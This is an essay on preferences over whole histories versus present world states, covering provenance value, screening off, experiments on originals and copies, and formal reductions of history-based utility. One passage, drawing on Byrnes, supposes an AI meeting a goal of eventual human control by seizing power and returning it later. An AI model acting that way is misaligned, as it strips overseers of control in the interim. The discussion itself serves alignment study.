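# Preferences over histories and preferences over current world states

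## States, histories and the question between them

A preference over states depends only on how the world is at some moment, while a preference over histories can also depend on how it came to be that way. In the usual example, a machine copies a painting atom for atom, and many people would still rather have the canvas the painter worked on. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called arts like painting autographic. Under his 1976 definition, which the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing reproduces in its *autographic* entry, an art is autographic if even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine. Music is not autographic. The definition covers only what counts as genuine, not whether being genuine is worth anything.

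An ordinary copy differs from the original in more than its origin. The original still exists somewhere, the copyist remembers making the copy, and there are probably records of the work. The example has to remove these differences to isolate origin. Suppose the machine burns the original one night and builds the copy in its place, and everything else (the ash, the machine, the memories of anyone who watched) ends up exactly as it would have been if the canvas had hung there undisturbed. The arrangement of matter in the morning is then the same whether or not the original was replaced. A thing's provenance value is the value it has because of how it came about. If the original has provenance value and the copy lacks it, no fact about the world that morning explains the difference.

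### Two histories with one ending

An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of states, objects and laws it uses to describe and predict the world. A model can be coarse, with states such as "the picture is on the wall", or fine, down to the position and momentum of every atom. A microstate is a complete description of the world at one moment, at the finest level the agent's model allows, so an agent with a coarser model has coarser microstates. In physics, the finest level is usually the particle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), a microstate of a gas of n molecules consists of 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. A macrostate gives only properties such as pressure and temperature, and is compatible with a great many microstates.

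A history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states the world passes through, past and future. It includes the agent and its actions, because they are part of the world.

A utility function represents preferences by numbers, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. A state-based utility function, U(s), gives a number to the world at a moment, whatever led up to it. A history-based utility function, U(h), gives a number to a whole history, so two histories that end in the same state may differ in value. Cut down to three steps, the painting looks like this:

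| History | Step 0 | Step 1 (night) | Step 2 (morning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | s₀: original on the wall | s₁: original on the wall | s₂: picture on the wall |
| h₂ | s₀: original on the wall | s₁′: original in ashes, copy half finished | s₂: picture on the wall |

In the morning, the state is s₂ after either history, so U assigns it the same value, U(s₂). A history-based function can give h₁ a 10 and h₂ a 4, because h₁ and h₂ are different sequences. At night, the two states differ, so U(s₁) and U(s₁′) can differ too.

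Adding up state values over time therefore captures only part of what a preference over histories can express. Let U(s) be 1 whenever the picture is on the wall and 0 otherwise, and let each step be a day. Then h₁ scores 3 and h₂ scores 2. If the picture hangs for another thousand days, the scores become 1,003 and 1,002, and the gap is still the one point lost on the night of the fire. Someone who cares about origins will probably object that the copy is worse on each of those later days. But from the morning on, the two worlds go through the same states, so no choice of U(s) makes the gap grow. A history-based function can make it grow, for example by counting only the days on which the painter's own canvas hangs, which gives 1,003 to h₁ and 1 to h₂.

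Any preference over states can be written as a preference over histories by making U(h) depend only on the state at one date. The reverse is not always possible, as h₁ and h₂ show.

The painting example stipulates an odd law of nature, under which s₁ and s₁′ both lead to s₂. Textbook mechanics has no such law. In the deterministic dynamics that statistical mechanics normally assumes, every state has exactly one past and one future, so two different trajectories can never meet. Under those dynamics, the fire would leave some difference behind, if only in the motions of a few air molecules.

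### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea of screening off in work on cause and time that came out in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. When the mercury drops (B), a storm (S) often follows, but the barometer does not cause the storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure (A) causes both. Once someone knows that the pressure has fallen, the barometer has nothing to add. If it is broken and the mercury stays put, the chance of a storm is the same as if it were working. In symbols, B and S are independent given A:

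P(B and S | A) = P(B | A) × P(S | A)

If P(B | A) is not zero, dividing both sides by it gives P(S | A, B) = P(S | A). Once the pressure is known, the reading does not change the probability of a storm.

In general, M screens off H from F when

P(F | M, H) = P(F | M)

Let H be the past, M the present state and F the future. The equation then means that if you know the present state completely, also knowing the past doesn't improve your predictions of the future. The same equation held for the pressure, although the pressure was a common cause of two later events, whereas the present lies between the past and the future.

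A process has the Markov property if its past states never help predict its future once its present state is known. Snakes and ladders has this property because the positions of the counters and the coming rolls of the dice determine the rest of the game, however the counters reached their squares. Blackjack lacks it if the state is just the cards on the table, since a player who remembers which cards have already gone can predict the next one better. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), treats the property as a restriction on the state rather than the process. The state has to include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future, so blackjack has the Markov property if the state also includes the discarded cards. For an agent that acts, the condition is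 that earlier states don't help predict what comes next once the present state and the agent's act are known.

This matters for the choice of world model. In a coarse model, two histories can easily end in the same state because the state leaves so much out. Those omissions also mean that a coarse state often fails to screen off the past. If the state records only that a picture of a certain appearance is on the wall, then learning that somebody made it last month helps to predict what a laboratory will find in the paint. The painting example needs two histories that share a final state, and that state must be so complete that knowing the past would not improve predictions. The copy must therefore match the original down to the atom, and the rest of the world must also be the same in both histories.

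Given all that, h₁ and h₂ have the same future, or the same probabilities for each possible future. An X-ray would show the same layers, visitors would be equally moved, and the picture would have the same chance of reaching a given price at auction. Knowing which night it had been would not help an outside observer predict what happens next. But the equation concerns only prediction. It contains no utilities, so any conclusion about what is worth wanting needs a further argument.

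### The present moment, future states and the whole course of events

"Caring about states" can mean caring about the next state or about the state one ends up in, and both are easy to confuse with caring about a history. The blog post *a confusion about preference orderings* illustrates the difference with an agent that likes state C best, then A, then B. The agent is in A and can reach C only through B. If it looks no further than the next moment, it stays in A, because B is worse. If it cares about where it ends up, it goes through B. The agent ranks the states the same way in both cases but applies the ranking to different times.

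Now suppose the agent minds having been in B. C then covers two different outcomes, because the agent considers C after being in B worse than C without having been there. No ranking of just A, B and C can express this preference. For such cases, the post suggests defining a larger set of states, with entries such as "in A after following a certain trajectory".

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between plans by looking at the world after the plan is complete, and typically long after. Other kinds of preference let the choice depend on anything, including what happens while the agent carries out the plan. Byrnes illustrates the difference with an example from a 2017 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a customer in a pizza restaurant pays a cent to swap an onion pizza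 for a pineapple one, another cent to swap the pineapple for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Byrnes points out that it is self-defeating only if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table. A customer who has no interest in pizza but enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen could reasonably pay a few cents for that.

The same post gives a more serious example. "The humans will eventually wind up in control" is a condition on a future state, so a machine could meet it by taking power away from people and handing it back much later. "The humans will remain in control" also applies to the whole period in between. One commenter objected to Byrnes's use of "consequentialism" for preferences over future states alone, arguing that a whole trajectory is also a consequence in the physical world. The objection seems right about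 the word, but the distinction between the two kinds of preference still holds.

A preference over histories can be entirely about things that have yet to happen, however, so Byrnes's distinction is not between past and future. When the customer decides to order the next swap, the waiter's running about is still in the future. The painting case is different because the part of the history that matters is already over for the person who wakes up and looks at the wall, though it was still undecided for whoever stood next to the machine the evening before.

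Some goals cannot be judged from the state of the world at any single moment. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo contrasts world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant, with world-trajectories, which run from beginning to end. In one example, an author wants to write a book so timeless that somebody reads it every year for a thousand years. The world may not contain enough information in any of those years to settle whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readings may be lost or false. In another example, which came from Rohin Shah, a musician wants to play the whole of a great song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo concedes in a footnote that if the laws of physics are reversible, the present state of the universe does contain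 all the information in principle, so he limits the claim to large-scale events.

The musician example also shows that the preference is about what happened, not what anyone believes. Textbooks on artificial intelligence make much the same point. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, says that a performance measure evaluates a sequence of states of the environment. It must not evaluate the agent's opinion of its own success, because the agent could then score perfectly by deluding itself. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for each clean square at each step, so its score is a sum of state values like the one above for the picture. They add that a robot that always does a mediocre job can reach the same average cleanliness as one that works hard and takes long breaks. A preference between these two robots depends on how cleanliness varies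 over time, not just on the total.

History-based utility rules out very little. Byrnes credits Shah with the observation, in a 2018 post, that an agent with preferences over universe-histories can show any behaviour and still be acting optimally. Whatever the agent did, we can assign the highest utility to all the histories in which it does exactly that, and less to the rest. So the fact that some U(h) fits a preference is no evidence that the preference makes sense.

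The comments on *a confusion about preference orderings* debate how bad this is. One commenter held that the proper objects of preference are complete histories of the world. The post's writer replied that nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and that a theory about them would have hardly any content, because the familiar arguments against circular preferences would no longer apply. The commenter answered by grouping histories by the features the agent cares about. Someone who likes a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday, is not being exploited. But suppose that for next Monday the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. Somebody selling tickets for Monday's shirt can swap the person's red ticket for a yellow one, then a green one, then a red one again, charging a dollar for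 the last swap. The person ends up with the original ticket and a dollar less. The objects of preference here are still sets of histories, and the money pump works anyway, provided that the person cares only about money and which shirt they wear on which day. The commenter seems to have the better argument. A theory of preferences gets its content from the list of features that count, and that list may include features of the past.

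One question the painting raises is whether valuing provenance requires a utility function over whole histories. Since U(s₂) is a single number, a person who prefers the original seems to have to either adopt some U(h) or give up the preference as a confusion. People seem to hold such preferences quite firmly, but the argument from screening off counts against them.

The other question is what happens to such preferences when the world model changes. A refinement replaces a model with one that splits its states into finer ones or describes them in more basic terms. A collector may have a settled ranking of histories described in terms of paintings, painters and owners, and later come to describe the same world in terms of atoms. The old model may have had two states, "the original is on the wall" and "a copy is on the wall", where the new one has a single arrangement of atoms. Or it may have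 had one state where the new one has billions, some containing a faint trace of the fire (a present physical feature that is evidence of it) and some containing none. The collector formed the old ranking without considering atoms, and now has to work out which of the old numbers apply to which of the new histories.

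## What people value when they value an origin

Philosophers who defend the value of origins mostly argue from particular objects. In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Shelly Kagan (1998) gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggested that people could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it, and that destroying it would make the world worse. The pen still exists. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Pen used by Abraham Lincoln to sign the Emancipation Proclamation*, Lincoln gave it to the abolitionist George Livermore in January 1863, through Senator Charles Sumner, and Colonel William R. Livermore gave it to the Society in 1911.

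Kagan's suggestion conflicts with an older view. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, so two things that are exactly alike must have the same intrinsic value. Philosophers traditionally equated intrinsic value with final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. On this view, an atom-for-atom copy of the pen has as much final value as the original, and anyone who prefers the original must want it for the sake of something else, such as a museum's ticket sales.

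Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that final value need not be intrinsic. Their best-known example is a dress that is valuable just because it belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means, because admirers really want a connection with Diana. They reply that this wish may explain how people came to value the dress, but people who idolise Diana do not simply find it useful. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it. The wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never go there.

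Many relations that can make a thing valuable do not involve the past. A stamp may be valuable because it is rare. Monroe Beardsley, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss, pointed out that the Post Office could remove this value without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. Rarity depends on how many such stamps exist now, so two worlds in the same present state cannot differ in how rare the stamp is. So even if final value can depend on relations, we need cases like the pen and the dress to show that it can depend on the past.

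### Does the value belong to the thing?

A follower of Moore can accept the examples but attribute the value to the fact that a dress which belonged to Diana exists (philosophers call such facts states of affairs). The relation to Diana is external to the dress but part of this fact, so on this proposal the fact's value is intrinsic.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can say which fact has the value. Someone who treasures the dress may think that nobody should destroy it without thinking that its existence makes the world better. Perhaps the valuable fact is that the dress continues to exist, given that it already exists, or perhaps only its wilful destruction would be bad. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested to them that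 the valuable fact is that the dress belonged to Diana, but they find that a strange thing to value.

They trace the proposal's appeal partly to an assumption that valuing something always means preferring or promoting it. People prefer that something be the case, and they promote its being the case, so on this assumption only facts can have value. But people also cherish, protect and honour things, and they cherish the dress itself rather than a fact about it.

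This dispute matters for utility functions because they assign numbers to states or histories, not to objects such as dresses. If Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are right, a function that ranks histories by what happens to the dress captures some effects of valuing it, but perhaps not the valuing itself. Whether a maximising theory can accommodate such values is a further question. Provenance can matter on either view, because a state of affairs can be partly about the past. For example, "a dress which belonged to Diana exists" could be true in one world and false in another even if both worlds are in the same microstate today.

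### Tucker's objection

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker argues that these objects cannot have final value on any account of final value that their defenders accept. Kagan traces the pen's final value to its instrumental value, since the pen helped to bring about a great good. But a thing has instrumental value because something else has value, and "because" is transitive, so the pen also has its supposed final value because something else has value. On one common account, final value cannot derive from the value of anything else, so the pen has none. The dress needs a slightly different argument, because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say only that it belonged to Diana. Tucker argues that the dress's value would be different if Diana had been a villain, so it must depend on the value of her life.

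According to Tucker, two other accounts of final value give the same result. On the fitting-attitude account, a thing has final value only if it is appropriate to care about it for its own sake. The other account requires the thing to contribute directly to the value of the world. A defender of the pen's final value could loosen these requirements and say that final value must not derive *only* from the value of other things. Tucker seems right to reply that instrumental value would then pass the test too, since a knife is useful partly because of its shape and not only because of the value of what people do with it.

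The argument is weaker where it concerns fitting attitudes. Tucker assumes that if it is fitting to care about a thing because something else is worth caring about, then it is not fitting to care about that thing for its own sake. But suppose a stranger pulls a man's daughter out of a river. The man is grateful because his daughter matters, yet his gratitude is to the stranger and is not just a way of caring about his daughter. An attitude to Lincoln's pen could work the same way. Another of Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples, a gun used at Verdun, is also awkward for Tucker, because a person who values the gun need only think the battle was important, not that it was good. Tucker also concedes that it is unclear how the argument would apply to the untouched wilderness.

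Tucker's own explanation is that the pen and the dress have sentimental value, which is relative to a person and is neither instrumental nor final. This fits some cases well. Matthes (2016), in *The ethics of historic preservation*, quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen on an eraser he had kept throughout his career. Cohen would have hated to lose it even if he could have replaced it with one of the same off-round shape and dingy colour, though nobody else had to care about it.

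But Tucker defines sentimental value, roughly, as the capacity to evoke our sentiments, which doesn't capture what Cohen valued in his eraser. If someone had secretly swapped it for a perfect copy, the copy would have evoked the same feelings and so, by that definition, had the same sentimental value. Cohen wanted "my eraser, with its history", and he would have lost it without knowing.

The value of Lincoln's pen is also probably not relative to particular people. *Engaging with the Past*, a Berkeley dissertation, proposes that an object has impersonal value if and only if it is appropriate for anyone to engage with it. By that test, a family heirloom has personal value, while the pyramids have impersonal value even though people may have different reasons to care about them. The pen seems closer to the pyramids. The dissertation also claims that there would be no reason to preserve even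 the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it, which is hard to reconcile with a wilderness staying valuable when nobody can visit it.

Even if Tucker is right about final value, little follows about provenance. If the dress derives its value from Diana's life, that value depends on a connection to the past, which a copy made last night lacks.

### Earned and stolen holdings

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), applied a similar thought to property. Under an end-state principle of justice, such as one requiring equal shares, whether a distribution is just depends on who ends up with how much. Under a historical principle, it depends on how people came by their holdings. In Nozick's own theory, which is historical, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it and to what they received by just transfer from somebody entitled to it, and past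 injustices should be rectified.

In a well-known example from Nozick, a million basketball fans each pay an extra twenty-five cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000. If the money was justly theirs and they paid willingly, Nozick thinks the new distribution is just, however unequal. If Chamberlain had instead stolen twenty-five cents from each fan, everyone would end up with the same amount of money as in the first case, but on Nozick's view the distribution would be unjust.

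Nozick adds that applying an end-state principle to a series of snapshots does not help. Adding up everything each person has held over the years would still not show who stole what. Adding up state values for the painting had much the same limitation.

If a thief swaps stolen banknotes for others of equal value, the victim's complaint is just as strong. Unlike with the pen, the history that matters is how the thief came to have the money, not where the particular notes came from. That history also doesn't depend on records, since an unrecorded theft is still a theft.

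### What a preference for originals could be

A collector who pays more for an original may just expect to sell it for more, or hope to impress visitors. Both depend on what other people believe. Those beliefs are part of the present state of the world, which was the same in the morning whether or not the painting had burned, so a state-based utility function can represent everything this collector wants.

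Another collector may believe that something of the painter remains in the canvas. Psychologists call this contagion, the belief that an object takes on a special quality or essence through physical contact with a person. Such an essence would be a present property of the canvas, so the believer's world model has two possible states for the morning, one with the essence and one without, and a state-based function can rank them. If there is no such essence, the preference rests on a mistake about what the world contains.

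A third collector accepts that the copy lacks nothing and that nobody will ever find out about the fire, but still prefers the canvas the painter worked on. Only this collector attaches provenance value to the painting in the strict sense, because the preference is about what happened and not about how things are now. People can have all three motives at once, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

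### Experiments with originals and copies

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom report five experiments in which participants read about an original and a duplicate. They tested whether people value originals more because of the creative performance that produced the work or because of the artist's physical contact with it.

*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 participants estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and the other half read that one artist had copied the other's painting. Everyone read that only one of each painting existed. Participants who thought the resemblance was a coincidence tended to give the paintings similar values, while those who thought the second was a copy valued it especially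 low and the first especially high.

This is fairly good evidence that people care about the past. In both stories, each artist had touched their own canvas, and neither painting was rarer than the other. The stories differed in what one artist had seen before starting work. But participants estimated value, and anyone who knows that copies sell for less could have given the same answers without caring about originality.

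The other experiment had 256 participants, who read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly when the sculptor had worked on it by hand than when machinery had done most of the work. This made far less difference for the furniture. The effect on the bronze was larger when the sculptor had made only one. Newman and Bloom take the result as support for contagion, but admiration for the sculptor's manual work as a past achievement could also explain it.

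Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, came closer to the philosophers' case. They asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that could make an exact copy of any object. Each participant considered one object, either a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated what the original and the copy were worth, how much they would like to own each, and whether each belonged in a museum. The researchers combined the answers into a score out of 100:

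| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Every gap between original and copy was statistically significant except the Indian participants' gap for the sweater. The two countries differed on the painting and the sweater but not on the bone or the rock. Gjersoe and colleagues then repeated the study with 609 new participants, asking only about money. They replaced Kennedy with the participant's favourite living celebrity and set the value of every original at $10,000. The same pattern appeared, except that Indian participants now valued the original sweater above its copy.

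The moon rock is the most useful object for separating the explanations. Nobody famous needs to have touched it, so a person's essence can hardly account for a gap of more than 30 points in both countries. The gap could reflect a concern with the rock's origin, or the knowledge that museums want real moon rocks, particularly as one of the three questions was about museums. The sweater results are also hard to explain by contagion alone. Gjersoe and colleagues cite earlier research in which Indian adults extended contamination beliefs further than Americans did, yet here the Indian premium on the sweater was smaller. Their explanation is that people in a more individualist culture place more value on links to particular individuals.

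Children are less likely than adults to think about resale, at least with their own blankets. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a fake "copying machine", a conjurer's cabinet into which a hidden assistant put replicas. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to than a copy of a favourite toy. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that the children were between three and six, and that a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy the special object. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

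Six-year-olds also saw the machine copy a metal goblet. Those told that the goblet was special because it was silver thought the copy was worth as much as the original, while those told that it had once belonged to the Queen thought the original was worth more.

Hood and Bloom suggest that the children attributed an invisible essence to the objects, which would mean they did not regard the copies as perfect. A later experiment makes this more plausible. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the duplicate had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. Scientific American reported that about half doubted the memories had been copied, and about 70 per cent did when the hamster had a name. A child who thinks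 the machine fails to copy everything may prefer the original blanket for something it has now that the copy lacks.

Adults' explanations are often ambiguous in the same way. In another study, Newman and two colleagues had 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn* and its duplicate. Participants were more likely to deny that the duplicate was the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*. One participant called the duplicate a copy of something the artist "poured his heart and soul into". That phrase could refer to the artist's past effort or to something of him that remains in the painting. Newman stressed that the results concern how people think about the value of originals, not what makes originals valuable.

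In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) tested whether people value celebrities' possessions because of contagion, market demand or mere association. They found that demand contributed but that contagion was the critical factor. In *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, Chambers (2025) describes a plan to replicate two of their experiments with 1,200 participants. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect the data, accepted the plan in May 2025.

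*Transforming Celebrity Objects* examined how replacing parts of a celebrity's object affects its value. The celebrity continued to affect the value only where the object consisted of parts or material the celebrity had touched. The paper compares the supposed essence to a residue, which stays where it is, rather than a germ, which could spread to new parts. But someone who cared only about the object's past would probably give the same answers, because the new parts were never near the celebrity.

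Most of these studies asked about money, which is a poor measure of what people value in art. *The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020) instead surveyed people about artistic quality, using 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries and 199 people who saw the same tapestries online. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer, and a Belgian firm had woven eight copies of each on computer-controlled looms. In both groups, participants who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's "true essence" rated their quality higher, by roughly a quarter of a point for each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale. Believing that the tapestries were unique or rare was associated with higher ratings only in the online group.

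Liao and colleagues had planned a stronger test. They told some participants how the tapestries were made before asking about quality and told the rest afterwards, but the timing hardly changed what participants believed about essence or rarity. That left only correlations, which are hard to interpret because people who already love a tapestry may be more willing to agree that it contains the artist's essence.

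### Pictures labelled as human or AI-made

Recent studies of AI-made art change what people believe about a picture's origin without changing the picture. In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 participants saw pairs of paintings, one labelled human-made and one AI-made, and rated how much they liked each. All the paintings were AI-generated, and each appeared equally often under either label, so a difference in average liking could come only from the labels. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, reviews research of this kind and reports that people rate identical works as less creative, less intentional and less authentic when they believe a machine made them. Some studies also found that people preferred the AI-made works when they did not know the works' origin.

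Resale value mostly doesn't affect how much people say they like a picture or how creative they find it, so these questions have an advantage over asking for prices. But an AI label changes more than viewers' beliefs about who made the picture. Dolese argues that AI-made art angers people by violating their expectations about authorship, and makes them uneasy because a machine is simulating human creativity. Viewers could give a lower rating because of either feeling, without placing any special value on human origin. Some viewers may also judge an ambiguous detail more generously if they think somebody intended it, and so see more in a picture when its label credits a human.

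Some uncertainty remains because each study rules out only some of the alternative explanations. A child's attachment to a blanket may come from a belief in essences, even though resale value cannot explain it. Demand from museums might explain the price of a moon rock, which has no person's essence to preserve. A better test would first ask people whether the copying machine had left anything out. Those who said it had not would then choose between the original and the copy, knowing that nobody, including them, would ever again be able to tell which was which. Anyone who still wanted the original would be valuing its provenance in the strict sense. Cohen might well have been one of them, since he said he wanted to keep his eraser only because of its history.

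## Whether the present state makes the past irrelevant to value

The argument against provenance value runs as follows:

1. The present microstate screens off the past from the future.
2. A difference between two pasts that makes no difference to the future gives nobody a reason to prefer one past to the other.
3. So the value of the world depends on its present microstate alone.

The second premise concerns only differences between pasts. A difference that the present state no longer contains, such as whether there was a fire in the night, has no effect on the future. The past as a whole does affect the future, since without the painter there would be no picture for tomorrow's visitors.

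In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Antti Kauppinen quotes a premise similar to this one from a 2016 textbook by Angner, that past events matter only insofar as they affect future outcomes. Kauppinen calls it the Principle of Future Exclusivity, and "future exclusivity" is a convenient name for the second premise too.

### How far screening off gets

Suppose that a past p has led to the present state m, and let U(p, f) be the utility of the history in which the future f follows p. The expected utility is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities:

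EU(p) = Σ P(f | m, p) × U(p, f)

Because m screens off p from f, we can drop p from the probability:

EU(p) = Σ P(f | m) × U(p, f)

But U(p, f) can still depend on p. Dropping p requires the further assumption that U(p, f) is the same for every past that leads to m, and no fact about probabilities implies that. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies people whose physical state has the Markov property but whose tastes depend on what they have consumed before, so the state that matters for their choices may be the entire history.

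Decision theory doesn't supply the missing assumption either. Kauppinen imagines someone who paid $120 to see one band and then gets a free ticket for a band they like better, playing the same night. An economist would tell them that the money is gone and that they should go to the better concert. But they may prefer using the ticket they bought to wasting it, even if that means seeing the worse concert. Those preferences are coherent, which is all that decision theory officially requires. Kauppinen does consider this person irrational, but bases this on a claim about value, namely that using the ticket would not make buying it a better investment. Future exclusivity needs the same kind of support, because it is a claim about what is worth caring about.

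### When a utility over histories reduces to one over states

To exclude the future, assume that every history h ends now, and let s(h) be its last state. A history-based utility function U reduces to a function of the present state if there is a function V such that U(h) = V(s(h)) for every possible history h. Such a V exists if and only if all possible histories with the same present state have the same utility.

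If V exists, and h and h′ both end in s, then U(h) = V(s) = U(h′). Conversely, assume that histories with the same present state always have the same utility. For each state s that some history reaches, choose any history that ends in s and let V(s) be its utility. The choice doesn't matter, because all histories that end in s have the same utility. Then U(h) = V(s(h)) for every h. If the future is still open, the same proof works for each possible future separately.

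A very small world shows the condition at work. It contains Ann, Bob and one coin, and no memories or records. Bob starts with the coin. At the next step Ann earns it from Bob, steals it, or does neither. After that, the state consists only of who has the coin, so the history in which Ann earns it and the history in which she steals it merge. Here are three utility functions for this world:

| History | Present state | U₁: does Ann have the coin? | U₂: how often has it changed hands? | U₃: did Ann get it fairly? |
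|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann earns the coin | Ann has it | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ann steals the coin | Ann has it | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | Bob has it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

U₁ is state-based by definition. U₂ is about the past, but it satisfies the condition because the coin changes hands once in both histories that end with Ann having it. U₂ therefore reduces to V(Ann has it) = 1 and V(Bob has it) = 0. No such function exists for U₃, because V(Ann has it) would have to be both 3 and −1.

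If whoever has the coin also keeps it at each later step with probability 0.9, however they came by it, then the present state screens off the past completely. U₃ is still as well defined as before. The first premise is true in this world, but someone with U₃ still values something other than the present state, which only future exclusivity could rule out.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study tasks that no reward function can express if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They acknowledge that rewards could depend on history instead, but this might require changing the set of states too.

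Under one-to-one dynamics like those of textbook mechanics, complete states never merge, so every history-based utility function satisfies the condition, and V(s) is the utility of the only history that ends in s. In philosophers' terms, utility then supervenes on the present state, meaning that utility cannot differ unless the state does. But V may be too complex to use, because evaluating an arrangement of particles could require running the laws of nature backwards to find out who painted what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains that supervenience does not guarantee reduction. There may therefore be no usable description, in terms of particles, of the states that contain an original. Someone who prefers originals could also accept that value depends on the microstate alone and still prefer them.

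### Grouping pasts by what they predict

A complete present state contains everything about the past that helps with prediction, and usually much more. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out how much of that information prediction requires. They consider a process that produces one symbol after another, and put two pasts in the same group if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. They call these groups causal states. One way to find them is to group pasts by the probabilities of the next symbol, then subdivide the groups by the probabilities of the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on.

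Suppose a night guard never works two nights running and, after a night off, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go in. There are infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, "worked last night" and "off last night", because nothing earlier changes the odds of the guard working on any future night.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the past and the future are independent given the causal state, and that no other grouping of pasts predicts better. Any other grouping that predicts equally well subdivides the causal states, apart from pasts with zero probability. They measure the memory a grouping requires by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each group. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which group the process is in. The guard is off two nights in three, so the two causal states require about 0.92 bits.

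Suppose the guard's daughter also cares whether the guard worked the night before last. She has to split "off last night" into "off both nights" and "worked, then off". With "worked last night", that makes three groups, each with probability one third, which take about 1.58 bits to distinguish. The split doesn't improve her predictions, because the guard tosses the same fair coin after either of the new groups.

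A preference for originals draws the same kind of distinction. The histories with and without the fire lead to the same predictions about the future, so they belong to a single causal state, but someone who values provenance still distinguishes between them. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that if one knows the present state, what has gone before makes no difference. They mean no difference to prediction, though out of context the remark sounds like future exclusivity. They were looking for the smallest memory that predicts as well as possible, and someone who also wants to evaluate the past may need a larger one.

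### Origin as an inert label

People often treat an object's origin as a fact about the present: this canvas *is* the original. A simple model can accommodate that way of talking. Let x(t) be the physical state at time t, which depends only on x(t − 1) and perhaps some chance. Add a label L(t) that depends on the previous label and the current physical state:

L(t) = g(L(t − 1), x(t))

The label has no effect on any later physical state. Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of a person, destroys the original, and then disappears without trace. The label changes from "original" to "copy", but the physical state the next day is the same as if the person had never gone near the machine. Someone who believes that the original person has died, and that this matters, is attaching value to the label.

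In a model whose states are pairs of x and L, this preference is state-based. But we can apply the rule to itself:

L(2) = g(L(1), x(2)) = g(g(L(0), x(1)), x(2))

Continuing in the same way, we can write L(t) as a function of the starting label and the whole path x(1), x(2), …, x(t). If we then remove the label from the model, a value that depended on the label now depends on the path. So the same preference is state-based in the model with the label and history-based in the model without it.

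For the path to matter, the label has to depend on the previous label. If the rule were just L(t) = g(x(t)), anyone who knew the physical state could work out the label without knowing the path. Ownership in Nozick's theory of justice fits this model well. The rightful owner of a house is whoever was the rightful owner a moment ago, unless a just transfer is taking place. A burglar who moves in does not become the rightful owner.

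Describing provenance as an inert label makes it sound suspicious, because science gives us no reason to believe in a variable that affects nothing. It may also seem hard to explain how anyone could think about such a variable.

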